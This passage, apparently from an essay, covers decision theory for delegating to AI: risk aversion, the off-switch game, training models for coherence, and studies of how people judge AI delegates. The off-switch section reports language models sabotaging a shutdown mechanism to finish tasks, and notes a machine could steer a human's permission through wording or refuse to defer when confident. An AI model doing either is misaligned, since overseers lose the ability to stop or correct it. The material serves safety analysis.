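The expert knows everything the principal knows and more, so she totally trusts him, and they want the same things. If she were an ideal agent, that would be enough to justify handing him every decision.

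More accurate experts aren't always better for her, either. In the table, each expert has the same attitude to risk as his principal.

| Accuracy of the signal | Value of delegating to the risk-averse principal | Value of delegating to the expected-utility principal |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.00 | 5.50 |
| 75% | 4.53 | 6.25 |
| 80% | 4.85 | 6.50 |
| 90% | 5.53 | 7.00 |

When the risk-averse expert's signal is 60% accurate, he doesn't trust it enough to bet, so he always takes the sure 5 and does no harm. At 75% accuracy he bets after a good signal, but the person delegating to him would prefer that he didn't. She gains by delegating only if his accuracy is above about 82%.

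The same calculation would make her refuse to see the signal herself, although by Good's theorem, free evidence never harms an ideal agent. According to *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019), Peter Wakker proved in 1988 that the theorem fails for any theory that permits violations of the sure-thing principle, a close relative of the independence axiom. In the Allais case, for example, someone who prefers lottery 1 to lottery 2 will switch to lottery 2 if she learns that her ticket is one of the first 11. If it isn't, both lotteries pay the same. Learning which group her ticket belongs to is therefore equivalent to getting lottery 2, which she likes less.

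Buchak's 2010 explanation is that evidence can mislead a person into a worse choice than they would have made without it. For an expected-utility agent, the chance of being helped always outweighs this danger, but it may not for someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if this attitude to risk is rational, avoiding evidence can be reasonable even for a person who cares only about having accurate beliefs.

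The principal can lose by delegating because the expert does what she would do if she had his signal. If he instead carries out the plan she likes best before he sees the signal, she can't lose, because one of the available plans is to ignore it. Campbell-Moore and Salow point out that people who make resolute choices can always accept free evidence for the same reason. An agent that follows instructions reliably may therefore suit a risk-averse principal better than a copy of her would.

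### Leaving the decision to a human

In the off-switch game, a machine decides whether to leave a decision to a human. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the game in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The machine can take some action, shut itself down, or wait and let the human choose between these two. The action is worth $u$ to the human and shutting down is worth 0. The machine wants what is best for her but is unsure of $u$, while she knows it. If she is rational, she allows the action when $u$ is positive and otherwise switches the machine off, so the machine can't do better than to wait:

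$$E\big(\max(u, 0)\big) \ge \max\big(E(u), 0\big)$$

This is Good's theorem again, with the human's decision as the free evidence. It seems to guarantee that a machine that has the right goal but is unsure how to achieve it won't disable its off switch.

Suppose the human will either gain 60 or lose 40 from the action. The table shows the value of acting, the value of waiting, and the highest rate of human error at which waiting is still at least as good as acting.

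| Machine's credence that the action is good | Value of acting now | Value of waiting, if the human never errs | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 54 | 6.9% |
| 0.99 | 59 | 59.4 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0% |

The more confident the machine is, the more reliable the human must be for it to defer to her. The last column is for a human who is equally likely to make either mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) studies this kind of human, who picks the worse option with some probability and is otherwise rational.

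Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, consider that model artificial and use a single-scale noise model instead. Under their model, the human rarely makes mistakes when a lot is at stake, which makes waiting more attractive. If the error in her comparison has a standard deviation of 20, she wrongly stops an action that would gain 60 about 0.1% of the time and wrongly allows one that would lose 40 about 2% of the time. The machine should then wait unless it is more than about 99.8% sure that the action is good.

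The machine in their game first learns about the human's utilities from a set of her earlier choices. They prove four results about when it should defer to her:

| | Machine certain of her utilities | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | Deferring is as good as anything else | Deferring is always best |
| Human sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | Depends on the size of the errors and of the doubt |

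Benavoli and colleagues add that a machine that is certain won't defer to a fallible human, even when the machine is mistaken. In 1,000 simulations, they gave machines 30 noisy choices to learn from. The version that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utilities, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. They also show that if asking the human lowers utility even slightly, a machine that is certain never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes.

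None of these models allows the human to have cyclic preferences. Suppose she prefers the machine's first plan to switching it off, switching it off to its second plan, and the second plan to the first. If the machine proposes the first plan, she lets it go ahead. If it proposes the second, she switches it off. She always makes the final decision, but the machine chooses which comparison she makes. The instruction to maximise her utility can't guide that choice, because she has no utility function. If her answers depend on wording, a machine could also get permission by choosing the right words.

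Gaps in a person's preferences cause a subtler problem. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a human who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the machine. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the machine will interpret this as error and have less reason to defer to her, even though she has made no mistake. They recommend letting her say that she can't compare the options, much as Regenwetter and colleagues recommend for laboratory experiments.

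The guarantee also requires a machine that aims at what the human wants. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Nobody had trained these models to maximise a user's utility while keeping track of their uncertainty about it, so the experiments don't refute the theorem. But they are a reason not to rely on the theorem for systems built in other ways.

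### When a result carries over

These cases suggest that a limit on ideal agents carries over to real ones if ideal agents could do anything the real ones can, but a guarantee carries over only if the real agents satisfy every assumption in its proof.

The rule explains why Herrmann and colleagues' requirement of posterior agreement doesn't apply to every agent. The exception was the agent that knew which state was actual, yet picked a worse option from one menu and the best option from all the others. No ideal agent could have made that set of choices, so a theorem about ideal agents couldn't rule it out. Irrationality can lead an agent to make choices that no ideal agent could make, whereas being slow, forgetful or hard to understand does not.

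A limit can also carry over because its proof doesn't assume the agent is ideal. This is why posterior agreement can be extended to agents with cyclic preferences, even though no ideal agent could behave as they do.

Guarantees about ideal agents often hold for real ones in a weaker form. In the off-switch game, a machine that is 90% sure its action is good should still defer to a human who errs 5% of the time. But using a result like this requires measuring the human's error rate, and if the machine is 99% sure, an error rate of 1% instead of 0.5% would change the answer.

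## Does greater coherence make an AI system a better delegate, and can people tell?

Some ways of making an agent more coherent guarantee better beliefs, but others make its beliefs much worse. Coming closer to the ideal agent therefore doesn't always make an agent a better delegate. Developers can't rely on improving an AI system just by training it to contradict itself less, and a principal can't rely on choosing the system that contradicts itself least. People also find it hard to judge which AI agent would serve them better.

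### Moving towards coherence

A bookmaker can take money from someone who has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. Her credences are also less accurate than they could be. Their squared-error score is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), and lower scores are better.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
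|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 improves her score whether or not it rains. The last two pairs are just as coherent, but they score worse than her original pair if it stays dry.

What distinguishes 0.5 and 0.5 is that they are the coherent credences nearest to hers. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a general version of this result. Let $q$ be a list of credences, $q^*$ the nearest coherent list, and $w$ the list of truth values. Then, whatever the truth turns out to be,

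$$\|q^* - w\|^2 \le \|q - w\|^2 - \|q - q^*\|^2$$

The score improves by at least the square of the distance moved, which here is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

In 2017 the philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel proved that if a person with incoherent credences moves them any distance along the straight line to the nearest coherent ones, she becomes more accurate whatever happens. This holds for many measures of accuracy besides squared error. They later showed that an incoherent person can approach coherence in a way that improves her accuracy and reduces what a bookmaker can take from her. According to Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel's argument seems to show that such a step makes credences better at representing the world and at guiding action, though he thinks the argument needs a small change. So even someone who will never be fully coherent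 has a reason to become more coherent.

But this result covers only one path toward coherence. Credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.15 in no rain are closer to coherence than 0.6 and 0.6, since they add up to 1.05 instead of 1.2, but they score worse if it stays dry, at 1.53. The result also doesn't help to compare different forecasters. Suppose one always says 0.5 and 0.5, and another says 0.9 and 0.2 on days when it rains nine times out of ten. The second is incoherent, but a principal should prefer her because her average score on those days is 0.19, compared with 0.50 for the first.

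An incoherent agent who updates by Bayes' rule can also become less coherent, depending on the evidence she happens to get. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) raises this as an objection to judging imperfect agents by how coherent they are. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that her barometer will warn of a storm, a 6% chance that it will warn and rain will follow, and a 6% chance that it will warn and the day will stay dry. The last two should add up to 10%, so she is off by only two percentage points. If the warning comes, she applies Bayes' rule by dividing both by 10%, which gives her a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. An agent that looks almost coherent in ordinary conditions may therefore become badly incoherent when something rare happens.

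Removing one fault can also make an agent worse if it has another. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when one of the conditions for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others may not be best, a result known as the theory of the second best. For example, suppose an agent can take a sure 5 or a bet that yields 10 or 0, measured in the principal's utility. The real chance of winning is 0.4, but the agent is overconfident and its credence is 0.6. If it is also risk-averse in Buchak's sense and weights a probability $p$ by $p^2$, it values the bet at 3.6 and takes the sure 5, which is what the principal would want. If a developer trains it to maximise expected utility but leaves the overconfidence alone, it values the bet at 6 and takes it, and the principal gets 4 on average instead of 5.

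The philosopher Mark Colyvan has a different worry about approximating the ideal. He argues that many supposed norms of rationality are simplifications that make a model easier to use. Physicists similarly assume that a fluid can't be compressed, without thinking that it ought to be incompressible. If exact credences are in the ideal only because they make the mathematics easier, an agent isn't less rational for lacking them. This is another reason to defend each requirement separately, as the money-pump arguments do.

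### When the better rule has cycles

Coherence also takes effort. Dragonevskiy notes that checking whether a set of credences is fully coherent is an NP-complete problem, so no known method stays fast in the worst cases as the number of claims grows. Psychologists who study "resource rationality" judge a way of deciding by weighing the quality of its decisions against the time and computation it uses. By that standard, leaving some contradictions unresolved may be sensible.

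Incoherence can even come from an improvement. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives an example with three cars, all with automatic transmissions.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheaper car makes transitive but rather foolish choices. Another buyer, using the kind of shortcut that Tversky studied, takes the safer car when prices differ by less than $1,000 and the cheaper one otherwise. He can end up choosing car A over B, B over C, and C over A.

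Suppose an extra star is really worth $1,000 to whoever will drive the car, which makes A the best of the three and C the worst. The first buyer chooses the worse car in every pair, which costs the driver an average of $1,200 across the three pairs. The second buyer does so in only one pair, and the average cost is $600. For a single purchase from a random pair, the second buyer is therefore the better delegate, despite having cyclic preferences.

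In matters of fact, too, a method that can produce cycles may be more accurate than one that cannot. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person can go through a list of clues, such as whether each has an airport, and stop at the first clue that separates them. This never produces a cycle. Waiting until one city is two clues ahead is likely to be more accurate, because a single misleading clue no longer settles the question, but it can lead to the judgment that A is larger than B, B than C, and C than A. At least one of those judgments must be false, but a transitive set of judgments can have all three wrong.

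An agent may also use different methods for different problems. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that having more methods tends to improve accuracy, because the agent is more likely to have one that fits the problem, but also makes conflicting answers more likely. An AI system that looks up some answers, estimates others and runs code for the rest faces the same trade-off.

These arguments apply to agents that have to save effort. A system that can multiply each star by $1,000 with almost no effort doesn't need the second buyer's rule, and the formula is transitive and more accurate. Cycles are much more dangerous in repeated trading, where small losses can add up without limit.

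Some choices that look incoherent are correct even though they save no effort. In 2007 the biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer described foraging animals that maximise their fitness and still choose intransitively. If two foods will both remain available, the value of eating one now can depend on being able to eat the other later, so a food may be worth more in one pair than in another. An ideal agent would make the same choices, and training the animal to choose transitively would make it less fit. A researcher who recorded only the names of the foods would count a cycle, but there is none if the description of each option includes what the animal can do next.

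### From axioms to penalties

Developers can nonetheless train for coherence directly. Andrews proposes doing this with representation theorems that apply to a finite list of answers, because the theorems of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage concern preferences over an unlimited range of options, which nobody can test. Each finite theorem gives a test that the answers pass if and only if some set of credences, some utility function, or both would explain them. Andrews turns each test into a penalty that measures how badly the answers fail. One penalty is the guaranteed profit from the best Dutch book, which he and Sarkar used to compare models' forecasts.

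Another uses shopping. Suppose a model goes to two shops with $10 each time.

| | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | What it buys | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges | $8 |
| Shop 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges | $8 |

In each shop it could have bought the basket it chose in the other and had $2 left over, so it apparently prefers the first basket to the second and the second to the first. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases fits some utility function exactly when it contains no such cycle of any length. The usual measure of the failure is how far the budgets must shrink before the cycle disappears. Here it disappears once each budget falls below $8, so the penalty is 0.2.

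This test is easy to pass if the choices are simple. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had average penalties below 0.003 in a 2023 study and did better than people in comparable experiments. But that study used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. A model's choices have more chances to conflict when there are many goods and prices.

The last penalty checks credences and utilities together. Suppose a model can buy dollars paid only if it rains and dollars paid only if it stays dry. On a small budget, it buys more rain dollars than dry dollars, although rain dollars cost more. For a risk-averse model, this makes sense only if it considers rain more likely. On a much larger budget, with no news about the weather, it buys more dry dollars, although those now cost more. Each purchase is reasonable alone, and the pair can pass Afriat's test, but no single credence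 in rain explains both.

A developer can generate millions of such problems without paying anyone to label the right answers. She can also word each problem in several ways and penalize any disagreement between the answers, which would discourage the sensitivity to wording that language models often show.

None of this affects the model's goals, so a surveyor who plans flawlessly to sink the boat incurs no penalty. Andrews says of a fully coherent model's beliefs and utilities that "both could be terrible". He also warns that the choice of axioms matters. Training a model to meet the full expected-utility standard would remove the caution about unknown odds seen in Ellsberg's problem, which some principals may want it to keep.

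### Training against a bookmaker

Coherence would be more valuable to a principal if it were a sign of accuracy. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Paleka and colleagues, which found that the consistency of language models' forecasts predicts their accuracy. This is useful because a principal can check consistency before the outcomes are known. But the link may exist mainly because accurate forecasts are bound to be consistent. In another 2025 study that Andrews cites, Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for forecasting real outcomes well, and its forecasts became more consistent although they weren't training it for consistency. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, since a model's forecasts can be perfectly consistent and still uninformative.

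Dragonevskiy's experiments illustrate the danger. He argues that ordinary training does not reward a model for being consistent across writing styles. Suppose one author asserts a claim, another denies it, and each writes half the texts about it. The first writes formally 70% of the time and the second 30%. A perfect predictor of text will give the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. Those probabilities are correct for predicting the texts, but a user's style is not evidence of whether the claim is true. More data of the same kind won't remove the inconsistency.

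He therefore trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on simple facts and also penalised it by the profit a bookmaker could make betting against it. The bookmaker could bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats, one Russian and one English. In the table, incoherence is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the probabilities the model gives a claim and its negation, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.1. The figures are medians for incoherence and averages across runs.

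| | Incoherence | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chains of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.237 | 55% | 72% |
| Facts only | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and bookmaker | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Second experiment: facts only | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Second experiment: facts, bookmaker and accuracy penalty | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

In the first experiment, the bookmaker almost eliminated the incoherence, but in two of the four runs the model became coherent without tracking the truth. One way it did this was to give every claim a probability of 0.5. Another was to give extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. In the rain example, the first corresponds to probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the second to 0.9 and 0.1.

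In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a penalty for squared error on claims whose truth he knew, and kept the best version from each run. The model was then coherent with no clear loss of accuracy, and eight of ten runs met his standard for stability. The accuracy penalty alone reduced contradictions between claims and their negations, but not those between the two formats, so the bookmaker was needed to reduce the latter.

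The method was less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters, where one run in four ended with 51% accuracy on new facts. That model also looked nearly coherent by his main measure before any of this training, largely because it was almost certain of nearly everything. These results show why a low incoherence score needs a measure of accuracy next to it, though the models were small and the claims simple, so the numbers may not carry over to larger systems.

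Moving a model's answers to the nearest coherent ones requires no training, but it doesn't always make them more accurate. When Dragonevskiy did this, accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on claims paired with their negations, but fell from 50% to 47% on claims he put to the model in two formats. The drop is compatible with the guarantee, which concerns squared error. If a model gives a true claim a probability of 0.7 in one format and 0.2 in the other, moving both to 0.45 lowers the total squared error from 0.73 to about 0.61. But it also leaves neither answer above 0.5, so the model goes from one correct answer to none.

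Training can also change what a model prefers. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open-weight model to have levels of risk aversion chosen in advance, and report that its choices matched the targets with high precision. This is closer to what a principal needs than coherence alone, since it gives the agent the principal's attitude to risk instead of just a consistent one. But someone has to know what that attitude is and communicate it.

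### Telling an agent what one wants

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two ways of conveying preferences to an AI agent, through example choices and through written instructions. Their subjects, 267 US adults, each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The researchers gave the choices to one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another. Each subject also picked one of the two agents to act for them. Finally, the subjects chose from 13 new pairs themselves, so that the researchers could measure how often each agent would have made the same choice as the subject. The subjects had good reason to write clear instructions, because their bonuses could depend on either agent's choices.

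| What the AI agent had | How often it matched the person |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from her choices | 73% |

Two well-chosen examples of a person's choices were as useful as her instructions. An AI model that saw the same choices wrote better instructions, so the fault was in her instructions rather than in the use of words. The AI's instructions were also more than six times as long and mentioned expected value far more often.

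The gap between instructions and choices was largest for people who departed from expected utility in the way Allais described. Among those who showed no such pattern in the first part, instructions worked about as well as choices. Each additional pattern, up to four, lowered the match rate by about 4 percentage points with instructions and by 2.6 with choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences are more complicated and so harder to put into words. One utility function describes an ideal agent's attitude to risk, but someone who also weights probabilities has to explain that weighting too.

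Even so, the ideal was a good approximation of how people chose. An ordinary expected-utility model, with one number for each person's risk aversion fitted to their 13 choices, correctly predicted 75% of their new choices, the same accuracy as the language model. A more flexible model that allows for the Allais pattern gave similar results. With so few choices per person, a simple and slightly wrong model may predict as well as a richer one.

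The subjects were poor at telling which agent was better for them. Among those for whom one agent did better than the other, only 56% had picked it, which isn't significantly more than the 50% expected by chance. Of all subjects, 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so they weren't choosing carelessly, but their expectations were wrong. People who picked the agent that had their instructions thought it would do better, when on average it did worse. Those who picked the agent that had their choices were right about which was better on average, but greatly overestimated the difference.

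This doesn't prove that people can't tell which agent is better. Only roughly 195 subjects had a better option, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 63%. The mistake also made a difference of only 3 percentage points, or less than half a decision in 13, so there was little for anyone to notice. And matching a person's later choices is an imperfect measure of how well an agent serves her, because the agent gets credit for reproducing a choice that she might regard as a slip.

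When the models had both a person's instructions and her choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. A person whose instructions and choices conflict may therefore get a different decision depending on which company's model she uses, even if the model has both.

### Expecting an AI to choose like oneself

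Judging an AI delegate is even harder for people when it knows nothing about them. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 people to make choices about money and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a user. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning first. Four of the tasks show the pattern.

| Task | People's average choice | Their average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
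|---|---|---|---|
| Bet some of 100 tokens on a 35% chance to triple them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Bet some of 200 tokens on a 50% chance of 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Give some of 100 tokens to a stranger | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In every task, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Learning a simple rule about AI wouldn't have helped much, because GPT-4o was more cautious than people with one bet and bolder with the other, and it was generous to strangers but rarely cooperated.

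People also expected the AI to resemble them personally. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted it would give away about 3.5 more. GPT-4o had no information about any of them, so its choices couldn't have varied with theirs. People who had more experience with AI did no better. Participants made a similar mistake when predicting other people, although their average predictions about people were more accurate.

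The researchers used a model from 2024, and newer ones may behave more as people expect. People's tendency to expect a machine to choose as they would is likely to last longer, because people choose differently from each other and can't all be right about the same system.

He and colleagues work out how these mistakes affect delegation. Suppose a principal has to decide how much to give to a charity. The right amount varies from charity to charity, with a standard deviation of $10, and researching each one is impractical. If she always gives the average amount, her mean squared error is 100. If she delegates to an AI system that knows the right amount but always gives $21 too much, the squared error is 441, so she should decide for herself. If she notices only half the bias, she expects the system's squared error to be 10.5², or about 110, and still keeps the decision.

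Now a developer reduces the bias to $19. She expects an error of 9.5², or about 90, so she delegates and gets an error of 361. The improvement leaves her worse off because it leads her to rely on a system that still isn't good enough. Greater coherence could do the same harm if people take a consistent manner as a sign of good judgment, though none of these experiments tested that.

### What a user can check

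The ideal standard can give such users a better test than resemblance. A principal considering an AI adviser can ask it, in separate conversations, how likely an investment is to make money and how likely it is not to. Even if she knows nothing about the investment, she learns that at least one answer is wrong if the two add up to 120%, though she learns much less if they add up to 100%.

A person can test whether an agent shares her preferences by withholding some of her past choices from it and checking whether it reproduces them. This works for large differences between agents but not for small ones. Ellis and Huang's two agents disagreed on a quarter of the questions. At that rate of disagreement, she would need more than a thousand choices to reliably detect a gap of 3 percentage points in how often the agents match her choices, but only about 25 to detect a gap of 20 points.

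She should also give more weight to mistakes that would lose her more. When one lottery was clearly better than the other, the agent that had people's choices matched them 99% of the time, and the agent that had their instructions matched them 95% of the time. On the hard questions, the rates were 69% and 66%. The gaps are similar, but she would usually lose much more from a mistake on an easy question, so an average match rate can hide an important difference between the agents. She should compare them by expected utility, multiplying the chance of each mistake by how much she would lose from it.

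Herrmann and colleagues suggest using the ideal as an anchor, and the results of He and colleagues indicate which way a principal should adjust from it in one common case. If she feels that an AI system would choose much as she would, she is probably overestimating the resemblance, so she should look at the choices the system has made before she hands over a decision that matters.
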